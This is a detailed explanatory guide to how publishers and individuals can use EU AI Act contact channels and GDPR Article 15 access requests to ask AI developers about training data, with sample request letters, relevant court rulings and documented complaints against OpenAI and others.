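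Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, argued that neither case could succeed on Article 86 yet and that both had other structural problems. One such problem in the Yettel case is surely that phone billing is not an Annex III area. The Court rejected further questions in the same dispute as manifestly inadmissible because the Bulgarian court had supplied too little information (*Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). No ruling yet supports using Article 86 to obtain source code.

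### Where to send a request

OpenAI has one form, *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry*, for downstream providers and rightsholders. People can use it to request model documentation or complain that the company has broken the Code's copyright chapter. The form's introduction doesn't restrict who may use it, but submitting a request doesn't create a right to the documentation.

Google's *EU AI Act Model Documentation Point Of Contact* is for the AI Office, national authorities and downstream providers, and visitors must select their role before going further. Rightsholders have a separate form, which Google's *Frequently asked copyright questions* describes as being for "concerns or inquiries" about compliance with the copyright chapter. A domain query fits this form better than OpenAI's, which mentions only documentation requests and complaints. Google has another form for requests to remove particular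 AI-generated content.

Anthropic signed the full Code, and so has promised contacts for both groups. These contacts are harder to find than its page on privacy requests about training data, which Anthropic says is for people asking about their personal data. A publisher asking about its archive needs the copyright contact instead.

Microsoft, Mistral AI and the other full signatories have made the same promises. A requester who can't find a company's contact page can use the contact details in its training summary. Meta and xAI have not promised a copyright contact under the Code, but a rightsholder can still write to their legal departments.

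A member of the public who is neither a downstream provider nor a rightsholder can expect little from asking a developer for information under the AI Act. The developer may send links to its training summary, acceptable use policy and information on crawlers, all of which should already be public. The Code also encourages signatories to consider publishing parts of their model documentation, in a passage included in the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*. Someone interested in the environmental impact of AI could cite that passage and ask a developer to publish the energy used to train a particular model, though the developer could refuse.

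No one seems to have published a developer's reply to a documentation request, domain query or copyright complaint made through these channels, so there is no good evidence on how often developers answer or how much they disclose. Downstream providers have little to gain from publishing the replies they receive, and may have agreed to keep the documentation confidential. Rightsholders have more reason to publish theirs, and even a refusal would be informative. The Code doesn't require companies to publish figures on the complaints they receive.

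### Worked example: a publisher with one website

Suppose a company publishes a regional newspaper on a single website and suspects that a large developer trained its latest model on the articles. The developer has signed the whole Code.

The publisher should first save its server logs, which show who visited the site and when, because hosting companies often delete them after a few weeks. It should also save its current robots.txt file and any dated older versions from its own backups or a public web archive.

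Next the publisher reads the training summary and saves a dated copy, since the developer may later change it. The publisher looks for its own domain, the names of the crawlers, the collection period and any public datasets. It may find nothing, since the AI Accountability Lab found no domain lists in the August summaries. If the summary names a version of Common Crawl, the publisher can look up its domain in that version's public index.

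Suppose the summary does name a crawler, and the publisher's logs show that a visitor using that name fetched 12,000 articles in March 2026, within the collection period. Other bots can use the same name, so if the developer publishes its crawler's IP addresses (the numbers that identify computers on the internet), the publisher should compare them with the visitor's. A match is strong evidence that the developer scraped the articles, but not that it used them for training.

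The publisher now sends a domain query through the developer's copyright contact:

> We publish [newspaper] at [domain] and hold the rights to the articles listed in the attachment. Under paragraph 16 of the Commission's explanatory notice on training summaries, please tell us:
>
> 1. whether you, or anyone acting for you, scraped this domain, and on what dates;
> 2. whether you used the content to train [model and version];
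> 3. whether you obtained content from this domain through Common Crawl or another third party's dataset, and which version;
> 4. which crawlers you used, and how they responded to our robots.txt file.
>
> If you cannot answer one of these questions, please explain why and answer the others.

The requester takes a screenshot of the completed web form before submitting it, because the form may not send a copy. The requester also keeps the confirmation, the reference number and every reply. The request can ask for an answer within 30 days, though that deadline has no legal force.

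The developer may never reply, or it may send a general statement about respecting copyright. If it answers "no", it may be referring only to its own crawlers. The publisher should write back once, quote the unanswered question, and then decide whether it has grounds for a complaint. Silence alone is not sufficient grounds, because answering was voluntary.

The publisher may have grounds for a complaint if its robots.txt file blocked the crawler on 1 February and the crawler fetched the articles in March, because the developer then appears to have broken Measure 1.3. With the complaint, the publisher should include the February version of the file, the relevant log entries in their original format, the IP check, a sample of the articles and proof that it owns the rights. It should ask what went wrong, whether the articles were used for training, and what the developer will do about it.

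If the publisher added the block only in April, this complaint fails. It is also weak if the publisher opted out in its terms of use but not in robots.txt. Signatories promise to follow robots.txt and other suitable machine-readable signals, but SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* (2025) reports that the Commission was still consulting in December 2025 on which other signals should count. The opt-out may still be valid under copyright law. The complaint is similarly weak if the articles came from Common Crawl, because the promise to obey robots.txt covers crawlers that the developer runs or has others run for it. The Code nevertheless leaves rightsholders' legal claims over third-party data intact.

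The publisher might instead find that the model reproduces long passages from its articles. To link these passages to training, the publisher should test the model with web search turned off. It should repeat the test a few times and save the full prompt and answer, the date and the exact model version.

If the developer rejects the complaint, the Code allows it to ignore an identical one, so the publisher needs new evidence or another forum. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which contain the duties on copyright policies and training summaries. The channel for downstream providers covers those duties, so a newspaper that has built its own archive chatbot on the developer's model could use it. A publisher without such a product has to consider mediation or a copyright lawsuit.

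## How to make a GDPR access request to an AI developer

Individuals are in a stronger position than publishers because Article 15 of the GDPR obliges companies to answer their access requests. Anyone whose personal data a developer uses can make a request, including people who have never opened an account with it. Personal data is any information about an identifiable person, even if it is public or false.

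The company must confirm whether it has data about the person, provide a copy, and explain what it does with the data, according to *Right of access* (2025), a short guide from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities. The copy must contain the actual data, not just a summary.

### What to ask for

A request for "all my data" is valid, but a company that holds a lot of data about the requester can ask which data or activities they mean. Asking specific questions at the start avoids this exchange and makes it harder for the company to reply with only a download link.

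| Item in Article 15 | What to ask an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Copy of the data | Account details, prompts, answers, uploaded files, and matching text in training datasets |
| Purposes | Whether the company trains models on the data, and which models |
| Categories of data | Whether it has drawn conclusions about you, such as an estimated age or a safety warning on your account |
| Recipients | Who has received the data, including contractors who review chats |
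| Retention | How long it keeps chats (including ones you deleted) and training datasets |
| Source | The website, dataset or data broker, if the data did not come from you |
| Transfers outside the EU | Which safeguards protect the data there |
| Automated decisions | Whether software alone made an important decision about you, and how |

A company can take much of this information from its privacy notice, but the EDPB expects it to tailor the text to each request. A general statement such as "We may share data with service providers" does not identify who received a particular user's data. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service (C-154/21), the Court of Justice ruled that a company must normally name the recipients if the person asks.

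### Identity and deadlines

The GDPR doesn't require an access request to follow a particular format, and the requester doesn't have to give a reason. The first copy of the data is free. Even a message to customer support counts, since the company should forward it to the right team, but using the company's privacy form or contacting its data protection officer is safer.

Account holders can most easily prove their identity by sending the request while logged in. A company can ask for more information only if it has reasonable doubts about who is writing, and only for what it needs to resolve those doubts. Someone who writes from their registered email address can therefore object to a demand for a passport scan. A passport is also not much help with requests about training data, because it confirms the requester's name but doesn't show which online mentions of that name refer to them.

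The company must answer without undue delay and within a month. If it receives the request on 8 December 2026, it has until 8 January 2027. It can take two more months, until 8 March, if the request is complex or the person has sent several, but it must tell the person about the extension by 8 January. The time limit may pause while the company waits for proof of identity that it had good reason to request.

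### Account and chat records

Account data is the easiest to get because the company stores a user's prompts, the chatbot's answers and any uploaded files under an account, and can find them automatically. The company can provide this data through a download button, a method the EDPB accepts for social media services. But a download of the chat history doesn't fully answer the request if the company also keeps other records, such as safety warnings or notes about the user that the chatbot uses to personalise its answers.

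Someone else's chats can also contain information about a person. According to the Swiss law firm VISCHER's guide *The right of access to large language models* (2024), the right of access typically covers logs of prompts and answers. The firm expects people to start using access requests to find out what a company's employees have told its internal chatbot about them. Such a request should go to that company, because it decides how to use the chatbot.

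It is harder to get a public chatbot's developer to search millions of strangers' conversations for the requester's name. The developer must also protect the strangers' privacy, and it may not know whether a conversation refers to the requester or someone else with the same name. It can remove other people's details from what it finds, but it can't cite their privacy as a reason to withhold everything.

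### Training datasets

A language model's training dataset is mostly text, which a computer can search for a name or a web address. But a search for "Anna Kowalska" across trillions of words would find pages about many different women.

Under Article 11 of the GDPR, companies that don't need to identify people for their own purposes don't have to collect extra information just to be able to do so. According to *Addressing GDPR's Shortcomings in AI Training Data Transparency with the AI Act* (Dehshiri, 2025), AI companies frequently argue that this applies to their training data. But Article 11 also restores the right of access when the person supplies information that identifies them. Anna should therefore send the addresses of pages about her, her old usernames and email addresses, and a few distinctive sentences from her posts, so that the company can search for those exact strings.

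A developer may also refuse a request by claiming disproportionate effort. Article 14 normally requires organisations to notify people whose data they obtained elsewhere, but not if this would take disproportionate effort. The EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce accepted that this exception could apply to scraped data, as Dehshiri notes. The exception excuses a developer from notifying millions of people unprompted. Article 15 contains no such exception, so disproportionate effort is a poor reason for refusing an individual's access request.

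If the search finds matching data, the developer must give the person a copy and any available information on the data's source. The developer does not have to rebuild a dataset it has deleted, so the person should use the request to ask whether the dataset still exists.

Dehshiri hoped that training summaries would help people justify their requests, for example by showing that a developer had scraped x.com in the years they posted there. Missing domain lists have largely prevented this so far, but people don't need evidence to make an access request.

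### Does the model itself contain personal data?

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and nobody can search it for a name. According to VISCHER, the French data protection authority has acknowledged that developers can't yet tell which weights relate to a particular person. The firm also thinks it is a mistake to look for individual weights, because a model produces a fact about someone from many weights in combination. It compares this to a photograph of a page, where people can read the text even though no single pixel contains a word.

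A model can give Donald Trump's date of birth when asked. Data protection authorities disagree about whether this means the model contains personal data.

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a 2024 discussion paper that large language models do not contain any personal data. On this view, training turns text into abstract mathematical relationships and probabilities. The Danish authority had already compared models to statistical reports, which contain conclusions about groups but no data about individuals. If Hamburg is right, people have no right of access to the contents of a model. A developer could answer a request fully from its chat records and datasets, and beyond those, people could exercise their rights only over what a chatbot writes about them.

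The EDPB took a different position in its Opinion 28/2024, published that December. It said developers cannot assume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model is anonymous only if the chance that someone could extract personal data it was trained on, by attacking it or asking it questions, is insignificant. The assessment has to consider every method that people are reasonably likely to use. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (Nolte, Finck and Meding, 2025) calls this "a very high bar to clear" and interprets the opinion as implying that most such models are personal data. That goes further than the EDPB, which left the question to case-by-case assessment.

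Hamburg's view is hard to defend as a general rule, because research shows that models memorise, and can reproduce, parts of their training data. Nolte and colleagues cite estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training data word for word. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, even 0.1% would be 10 billion tokens, if the rate held at that size. The estimates date from 2024 or earlier, so they may not fit today's models. Larger models memorise more, and models are more likely to memorise text that appears often in their training data. Attackers have also extracted training data that models did not reveal in normal use.

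The same research suggests most people would find little about themselves in the weights. Trump's birthday is on a huge number of web pages, while a private person's address may be on one. Max Schrems, the Austrian privacy campaigner, is somewhere in between. VISCHER guesses a model would associate his birthday with October 1987 but not with a particular day, because the training data did not give the day consistently. Asking about the weights therefore makes most sense for people who are well known or who have seen the chatbot give correct details about them with web search turned off.

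If a model does contain someone's data, the developer has to find some way to provide it. VISCHER suggests four:

- running standard prompts such as "What do you know about [name]?";
- letting the person write the prompts;
- searching the logs for earlier answers about the person;
- telling the person which of their data, or at least which sources, went into the training.

The firm considers the log search closest to the purpose of the law, because it shows what the developer has done with the data. It is also more useful to the requester, who can usually run prompts on a public chatbot without help but can't search the developer's logs or datasets.

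VISCHER also argues that two companies may have to answer access requests about the same model differently. In its view, OpenAI processes personal data when ChatGPT answers questions about people, but a company that uses the same GPT model only to translate documents gets no personal data from the model itself, because the names in its translations come from the documents.

Asking for a copy of the weights is unlikely to work. *How to handle GDPR data access requests in AI-driven personal data processing*, an article on the OECD's AI website, argues that a request for a whole model could be excessive, but that a company can't refuse a request just because it uses AI. It is more useful to ask whether the developer considers the particular model anonymous, and which tests it based that on. Article 15 does not clearly require the developer to describe the tests, but a data protection authority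 can demand that information.

### Outputs

If a developer has stored a chatbot's answer about someone, the answer is part of the chat records and the developer can search for it. The right of access covers only existing data, so the developer doesn't have to predict what the model might write about a person.

People who want to know what a chatbot writes about them can test it as a publisher would, but with web search both on and off. Comparing the answers helps with the question about sources, because a false claim that the chatbot found through a web search can be traced to a page. If the model made the claim up, the developer may have no source to disclose, but the person can still ask for a correction.

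### A sample request

This request is for someone who has an account and also suspects that the developer scraped pages about them:

> I am making an access request under Article 15 of the GDPR. My name is [name] and my account uses [email address]. Please send me a copy of my personal data and all the information listed in Article 15(1) and (2). Please include: (a) my prompts, uploads and the answers I received, with any warnings, scores or notes on my account; (b) any text in your training datasets that matches any web address, username or phrase in the attachment, and where you got it (if you have deleted a dataset, please tell me when); (c) whether you have trained a model on my chats or uploads, and which one; (d) whether you consider [model and version] anonymous and, if not, the data about me that it contains; (e) other stored outputs about me, with other people's details removed where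 necessary; (f) the names of the recipients of my data; and (g) any decision about me that you made by automated means alone, with an explanation. If you refuse part of this request, please give your reasons and answer the rest.

Someone without an account can leave out the first and third points.

### Explanations of automated decisions

Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when software alone makes a decision that has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. An automatic refusal of credit is such a decision, but a chatbot's answer normally is not. People can already use this right, unlike the similar one in Article 86 of the AI Act.

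The main judgment on how much a company must explain is the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet, which carried out the assessment, then gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she should get the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and a list of scores covering a full year so that she could check the result. The Court of Justice was more concerned with whether she could understand the explanation. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets her see which of her data it used. Neither a formula alone nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The Court suggested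 that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. She could also demand the credit profile that had actually led to the refusal.

The Court added that a complex system does not free a company from the duty to explain. An employer that rejects applicants automatically with a neural network can't simply reply that nobody knows how the network works. But it doesn't have to hand over the algorithm, so Article 15(1)(h) is a poor way to get technical details of a model.

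Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company making this argument must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides what the person may see. The Court also held that EU law does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. The judgment concerns automated decisions, but the Court relied on its earlier case law on access to personal data in general. If an AI developer claims that its training data is a trade secret, the person requesting access therefore has a good argument for the same procedure.

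### When a request is abusive

A company can charge a fee or refuse to act if a request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive", for instance because the person keeps repeating it. The company has to explain why.

On 19 March 2026 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that even a first access request can be excessive, according to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026). The company must prove that the person made the request to create grounds for compensation, and not to learn about or check the use of their data. In this case, a man living in Austria had subscribed to the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a family-run optician in Germany, and made an access request 13 days later. The optician refused, citing reports that he regularly did this to companies and then claimed compensation. He demanded at least €1,000 for the refusal. The Court left it to the local court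 in Arnsberg to decide whether he had made the request to create grounds for compensation.

*C-526/24 Brillen Rottler* (2026), a commentary on a consumer law blog, explains that a history of similar requests and claims can support a refusal but is not enough by itself. The court must also consider whether the person provided the data voluntarily, why they did so, how long they waited before making the request, and how they behaved. Arthur Cox, a law firm, points out that companies still can't issue blanket refusals and doubts that many other cases will involve such clear evidence.

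An AI developer would find it especially hard to prove abuse by someone whose data it had scraped, because that person never chose to provide it. Someone who opens a chatbot account, makes an access request the next day and demands money the day after is much more vulnerable to an accusation of abuse. Requesters don't have to give a reason, but they can easily add a sentence saying that they want to check whether their data is accurate and lawfully used.

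The ruling also lets people with genuine requests claim compensation for a wrongful refusal, even if the company did nothing else wrong with their data. They must prove that the refusal harmed them, and the harm can be a loss of control over their data or uncertainty about what the company has done with it.

A person may also request their data for a purpose other than data protection. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled in favour of a patient who wanted a copy of his dental records because he suspected malpractice (C-307/22). A novelist considering a copyright claim can therefore make an access request, but she will get only her personal data.

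### After a refusal

A company that refuses must give its reasons within a month and tell the person that they can complain or go to court. If the company has overlooked a question, a short reminder may be enough. Otherwise, the person can complain free of charge to the data protection authority where they live or work, or where the breach took place. The complaint should include the request, proof of when it was sent, the company's replies and a list of the unanswered questions. The authority may have to work with its counterpart in the country where the company has its main EU office, which for many large American developers is Ireland.

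The authority's powers extend to datasets that the person could never see. People can also sue the company in their own country, whether or not they have complained to the authority, but they then bear the cost and risk of a lawsuit.

Either route can be slow. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to explain its assessment. The company challenged the order and lost in court in October 2019. The city of Vienna then declined to enforce that decision because it thought the company had already provided enough information. The woman had to sue again, and the Court of Justice did not rule until February 2025.

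### The proposal to narrow the right

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus, would make it easier to refuse access requests. It is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which became law in July 2026. Recital 35 of the proposal says that people should not abuse the right of access "for purposes other than the protection of their data". Its example, a person who provokes a refusal to claim compensation, closely resembles the Brillen Rottler case. The company would still have the burden of proof, but the quoted wording could cover much more than this example.

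*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a study that tested the proposed changes on four past workplace disputes. In one, six Uber drivers used access requests to find out how the company's systems affected their work, and an Amsterdam appeal court largely supported them in 2023. Under the proposed changes, a company like Uber could object that its drivers were only collecting evidence for an employment dispute. The study was for the European Trade Union Institute, which is not neutral, but the concern follows fairly directly from the wording of the changes. The novelist could face the same objection, though it should not apply to a man who wants to know whether a chatbot has false information about him.

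The Commission also proposed narrowing the definition of personal data, so that some pseudonymised data would fall outside the GDPR. Pseudonymised data does not identify anyone on its own but can be linked to a person with additional information. Nolte and colleagues argue that personal data inside a model can be seen as pseudonymised, so a narrower definition might have strengthened the case that model weights fall outside the GDPR.

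The national governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They do not want to change the definition. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that they would instead add rules on pseudonymisation meant to make AI training easier. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position.

The European Parliament is expected to settle its position in February 2027, and only then can it start negotiating with the governments. The final text may be quite different, since the privacy group noyb counted more than 1,000 proposed amendments on privacy (*Ranking*, 2026). Anyone making an access request this winter can still rely on the current rules.

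## What GDPR access requests have obtained

Few people have published the answers they got from AI developers. Three access requests to language model developers are publicly documented in detail, all of them to OpenAI. There is no sign that any of the three people received a copy of any training data. Older requests to Clearview AI, a face search company, and to the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola obtained much more, largely because those companies can look people up.

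### A search for one email address

On 17 June 2023, someone asked OpenAI for a copy of all their personal data that it had used to train any model, its legal basis for using the data, and the names of everyone it had got the data from or shared it with. They were not satisfied with the answer and complained to the Dutch data protection authority in October. The Dutch authority passed the case to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, whose *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes what happened next.

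In October 2024 OpenAI sent the person a copy of the data it held about them, along with the categories of data, the recipients and its retention policy. It explained its training only in general terms, saying that it uses information publicly available on the internet. The person replied the next day that they were still dissatisfied because OpenAI did not make their data easily accessible.

OpenAI then explained that its training data is unstructured and has no index of people. It could search for a verified identifier, such as an email address, but this would not find everything about a person. It had searched for the requester's identifier and found nothing. It also promised to filter the requester's verified data out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account.

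This helps later requesters because it shows that OpenAI can search its training data for an exact string. A developer that calls such a search impossible now has to explain why OpenAI could do it. But an email address is a poor search term, because someone can appear on hundreds of web pages that don't give their address, and some developers try to remove personal data from scraped text before training. URLs, usernames and distinctive sentences should work better, though nobody seems to have shown yet that OpenAI will search for them.

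The Irish authority never ruled on whether the search was good enough. It asked the person to say within a set time if they were unhappy with the outcome, heard nothing, and treated the complaint as withdrawn. The case closed in May 2025, almost 23 months after the request. The person spent much of that time waiting for regulators. The Dutch authority had the complaint for six months, and the Irish authority took almost six more months to write to OpenAI, which then answered within three weeks.

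### Olejnik's complaint in Poland

Łukasz Olejnik, an independent security and privacy researcher, asked ChatGPT for his biography in early 2023. The answer gave the wrong title and date for one of his papers and credited him with several articles he had not written. On 27 March he asked OpenAI to correct the mistake about the paper and to give him all the information it had about him, including the external data it had used.

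*Complaint Against Unlawful Processing of Personal Data*, by Olejnik's lawyer Gawronski (2023), describes the correspondence that followed. OpenAI first treated the request as settled because it had blocked ChatGPT from answering questions containing Olejnik's name. In April it wrote that it could not correct the text but could stop ChatGPT from generating his name, and attached a document on its data processing. Olejnik asked again about the categories, sources and recipients of his data. In May OpenAI sent him links to lists of contractors and security measures. Its last message, in June, gave some general information on how the models work, where OpenAI gets personal data and which companies belong to its group. Olejnik wrote that after three months it still seemed impossible to get an explanation of what was happening.

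Olejnik also asked for the logic behind any automated processing. OpenAI replied that a person always writes the prompt, so a human is always involved and the rules on automated decisions don't apply. This argument is weak because typing a question is not the same as reviewing the answer. OpenAI was probably right that the rules don't apply, though, because a chatbot's biography of someone is hardly a decision in the legal sense.

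The complaint is weaker where it treats ChatGPT's explanation of its own workings as a description of what the system did. Olejnik asked ChatGPT how it had worked out that he was male, and it answered that it had used photos and biographical information from several sources. A chatbot can invent such an explanation as easily as it can invent a paper, so these answers aren't reliable evidence of what a developer holds.

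The Polish authority confirmed in September 2023 that it was investigating (Reuters, 2023, *Poland investigates OpenAI over privacy concerns*). In May 2025 its president expected to decide within weeks (Newman, 2025, *OpenAI's ChatGPT to face data protection decision in Poland in coming weeks*). No decision seems to have become public since. Skowron wrote in July 2026 that the authority had been failing to cope with algorithms' errors for three years (*RODO zabija rozwój AI?*). He did not name Olejnik's case, but his description fits it.

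The complaint also asks the authority to obtain OpenAI's data protection impact assessment for ChatGPT, the company's own analysis of the product's privacy risks. Unlike an individual's data, the assessment would cover the whole service, but it would go to the authority, and Olejnik might never see it.

### noyb's two complaints

The privacy group noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority on 29 April 2024 on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. It concerned both the error and the person's inability to get access to the data behind it. noyb's log of the case, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, shows how slowly it has moved.

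The Austrian authority tried to get the two sides to settle in May. In June OpenAI sent the person a further reply, which noyb still considered incomplete. In July the authority barred noyb from inspecting a letter from OpenAI. In August it confirmed that the letter, which it had already sent to noyb in full, was not confidential. In September it decided that the case was not its responsibility alone. In January 2025 the Irish authority passed the complaint to its complaint-handling unit. The complaint was still pending in December 2025, more than a year and a half after noyb filed it.

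The better-known Norwegian complaint, from March 2025, is about accuracy. ChatGPT had falsely described a man as the murderer of two of his children. noyb asked the Norwegian authority to make OpenAI delete the output and adjust its model, but did not ask it to enforce an access request. Ireland has taken over this case as well, and it was still open in early 2026.

No court or data protection authority appears to have decided how much of its training data a language model developer must search to answer one person's access request. Italy fined OpenAI €15 million for other breaches of the GDPR, but *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (Cross-Border Data Forum, 2026) reports that the Court of Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026. A developer that gives a minimal answer today therefore has little precedent against it.

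### Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Mistral

No one seems to have published a comparison of how several language model developers answer the same access request. The closest work is *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which assesses the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as of May 2025, mainly against Californian law. All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept chats indefinitely. The policies often lacked essential information, and OpenAI's rules on chat data were spread over at least six documents.

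King and colleagues did not send any access requests, so their study can't show what a user in the EU would receive. It does suggest that users would do well to ask whether the company trained on their chats. Users can't learn this from a privacy policy that allows training on chats by default, but the company should be able to check it from its account records and the user's settings.

### Clearview, Uber and Ola

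Clearview AI has collected billions of photos from the web and sells a search engine for faces, mainly to the police. In early 2020 Matthias Marx, a security researcher in Hamburg, sent the company a photo of himself and asked what it had on him. Clearview sent back two old pictures of him that it had found online. Marx complained to Hamburg's data protection authority, which in January 2021 told Clearview to delete the mathematical template it had made of his face, though not the pictures.

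Others used requests to start larger cases. In Greece, a complaint about one person's access request led to a €20 million fine against Clearview in July 2022. The Dutch authority fined the company €30.5 million in 2024 and found, among other things, that it did not cooperate with access requests. Clearview denies that the GDPR applies to it, and European regulators have struggled to make it comply, so a request to Clearview may not work today even though Marx's did.

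The Uber and Ola drivers could sue in Amsterdam, where both companies had their European base. They first went to court in 2020, with support from a British drivers' union and Worker Info Exchange, a group that helps workers get their data. They wanted their trip data and ratings, and an explanation of how software allocated rides, set fares and flagged drivers for fraud. A lower court rejected many of their demands in March 2021.

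The Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave three judgments on 4 April 2023 and largely sided with the Uber and Ola drivers. One concerned drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its systems detected supposed fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic. In the other two, the court treated several systems as automated decision-making, including Uber's ride allocation and dynamic pricing and Ola's fraud scores. The companies had to explain the main factors in these decisions, and the court rejected their general claim that trade secrets prevented this.

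The judgments did not immediately produce the information, and in October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for not properly explaining to two of the drivers why it had closed their accounts. The judgments still went further than any result of requests to OpenAI, because they required the companies to explain how the software made its decisions. The Court of Justice's later Dun & Bradstreet ruling gives people elsewhere in the EU a similar argument.

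### Why a training dataset is harder to search

Clearview's software turns each face into a list of numbers, so that two photos of the same person produce similar lists, and stores the list with the photo and its web address. To answer Marx's request, the company only had to upload a photo of him and look at the matches, as its customers do. Uber can look up a driver's data by account, because it has to file trips, payments, ratings and fraud warnings that way to pay its drivers.

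A language model's training dataset has no key for looking up a person's data. Developers typically organise its billions of passages by source, language or quality. Searching for exact text finds only strings that the requester already knows, so it can't find someone whom a passage describes only as "the dentist on our street".

A developer that says it has no index of its training data is describing its own decision as much as a technical limit. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit that publishes its training data, released OLMoTrace, which finds word-for-word matches between a model's answer and trillions of tokens of training text within seconds. A company that trains models on this scale could build something similar for access requests.

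Developers can reasonably object that the index would cost money to store and maintain, and that a tool that finds every mention of a person in a huge collection of scraped text would itself be a privacy risk. Both objections are stronger against a permanent index than against a one-off search. A developer could collect a month's requests, search the dataset once for all the strings, and delete the results after replying. This search would miss the dentist but find an exact quotation from a blog post.

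### What studies of other requests have found

Requests for account data have been much more successful. *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses* (Pöhn and Gruschka, 2025) reports tests of seven large online services using two people's real accounts, most of which were more than ten years old in 2023. One user took precautions such as blocking scripts, and the other took none. The paper compares the data received in November 2023 with the services' privacy policies and with exports from November 2018.

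| Service | Time until the data arrived | Files in the export | How understandable the researchers found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Under 3 days | 15,906 | Poor |
| Apple | Under a week | 51 | Poor |
| Facebook | Under 3 days | 616 | Good |
| Google | Under a day | 5,414 | Mixed |
| LinkedIn | Under 2 days | 33 | Good |
| Microsoft | Under 5 minutes | 1 | Poor |
| WhatsApp | Under 3 days | 5 | Good |

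No service met all the requirements. Microsoft was the fastest but did worst overall, sending one of the two users a single file on app use, with no account or email data. The other user received nothing because of problems with the request process. The ratings are partly subjective, since LinkedIn did well for clarity despite sending only spreadsheet files without a guide.

The exports revealed things the users did not know. Amazon's video app had recorded around 20 locations a day for someone who seldom used it, and LinkedIn had inferred users' gender or date of birth. Amazon had also put both users, one of them a man, in a shopping profile that included "female" and "shoes".

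Amazon's 2023 export contained 44 files of data from 2018 or earlier that its 2018 export had left out. Apple also left out data in 2018. Users could not have known this at the time, because an incomplete export looks much like a complete one. The problem is worse with training data, because a requester who is told "no match" has nothing to inspect.

Two accounts are a small sample, but the result agrees with earlier work. Pöhn and Gruschka cite a 2022 study by Bowyer and colleagues in which ten people each made four or five requests and often got poor or unlawful answers. Neither study covered chatbot records or training datasets.

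Regulators assessed compliance somewhat more favourably than Pöhn and Gruschka did. In January 2025, the EDPB reported on a coordinated check of the right of access, in which 32 authorities received responses from 1,185 organisations. Two thirds of the authorities rated compliance between average and high, and larger organisations tended to do better. The problems included missing internal procedures, excessive demands for identity documents, and refusals that interpreted the exceptions too broadly. The check relied heavily on questionnaires, so it mostly measured how organisations described their own practices. Pöhn and Gruschka examined the files themselves, which probably explains much of the difference in findings.

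### Facts about a person, seldom about a model

A successful access request usually produces information about one person, such as a list of locations, an inferred birthday or two forgotten photos. When software makes a serious decision about someone, a request can also obtain part of the logic behind it, as it did for Uber and Ola drivers. The same logic applies to everyone the software assesses, so the public can learn something about the whole system from one driver's case.

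People have fewer ways to use access requests to learn about a general-purpose language model, because it is seldom used to make decisions about people. A person can't use the GDPR to ask for a model's safety tests, size or overall mix of training data, because none of these is their personal data. At most, they could learn that a particular page about them was in the training data. That would still be useful while training summaries lack domain lists, because it would show that the developer had used at least one page from that website.

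### Could many people find out more together?

Coordinated requests have worked on other companies. In 2011 Max Schrems, then a law student in Vienna, obtained more than 1,200 pages of his own data from Facebook, including messages he had deleted. He published instructions for making the same request, tens of thousands of people followed them, and Facebook expanded its tool for downloading data. More than 170 French Uber drivers later complained together through a human rights group, partly about how hard it was to get their data. The Dutch data protection authority announced a €10 million fine against Uber in January 2024.

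Those campaigns improved the way companies answer requests, while a German project called OpenSCHUFA used requests to study an algorithm. In 2018 more than 2,000 people requested their records from Schufa, Germany's main credit agency, and donated them to the campaign groups AlgorithmWatch and Open Knowledge Foundation Germany. Journalists who analysed the records found that some people had poor scores even though Schufa held no negative information about them, a pattern nobody could have established from one file. The project did not reconstruct Schufa's scoring formula, and its volunteers were not a random sample of the population.

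The method suits a credit agency because the agency gives each person a comparable score. With a language model, people would do better to investigate where the training data came from. Suppose 30 members of an online forum each choose one of their old posts at random and ask a developer to search its training data for the post's web address and a distinctive sentence from it. If the developer trained on a tenth of the forum's posts, the chance of no matches would be 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4%. If it trained on only one post in a hundred, the group would need about 300 people to make that chance about as low.

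A few matches would be strong evidence that the developer had used the forum. Finding none would be much weaker evidence that it hadn't, because the calculation assumes that the developer searches properly for every string. The developer might search only for email addresses, as OpenAI did for the Dutch complainant, or the text might have changed slightly during processing. The group could test the search by including posts known to be in a public dataset that the developer names in its training summary. Failure to find those posts wouldn't prove that the search was inadequate, since developers usually discard much of a public dataset before training.

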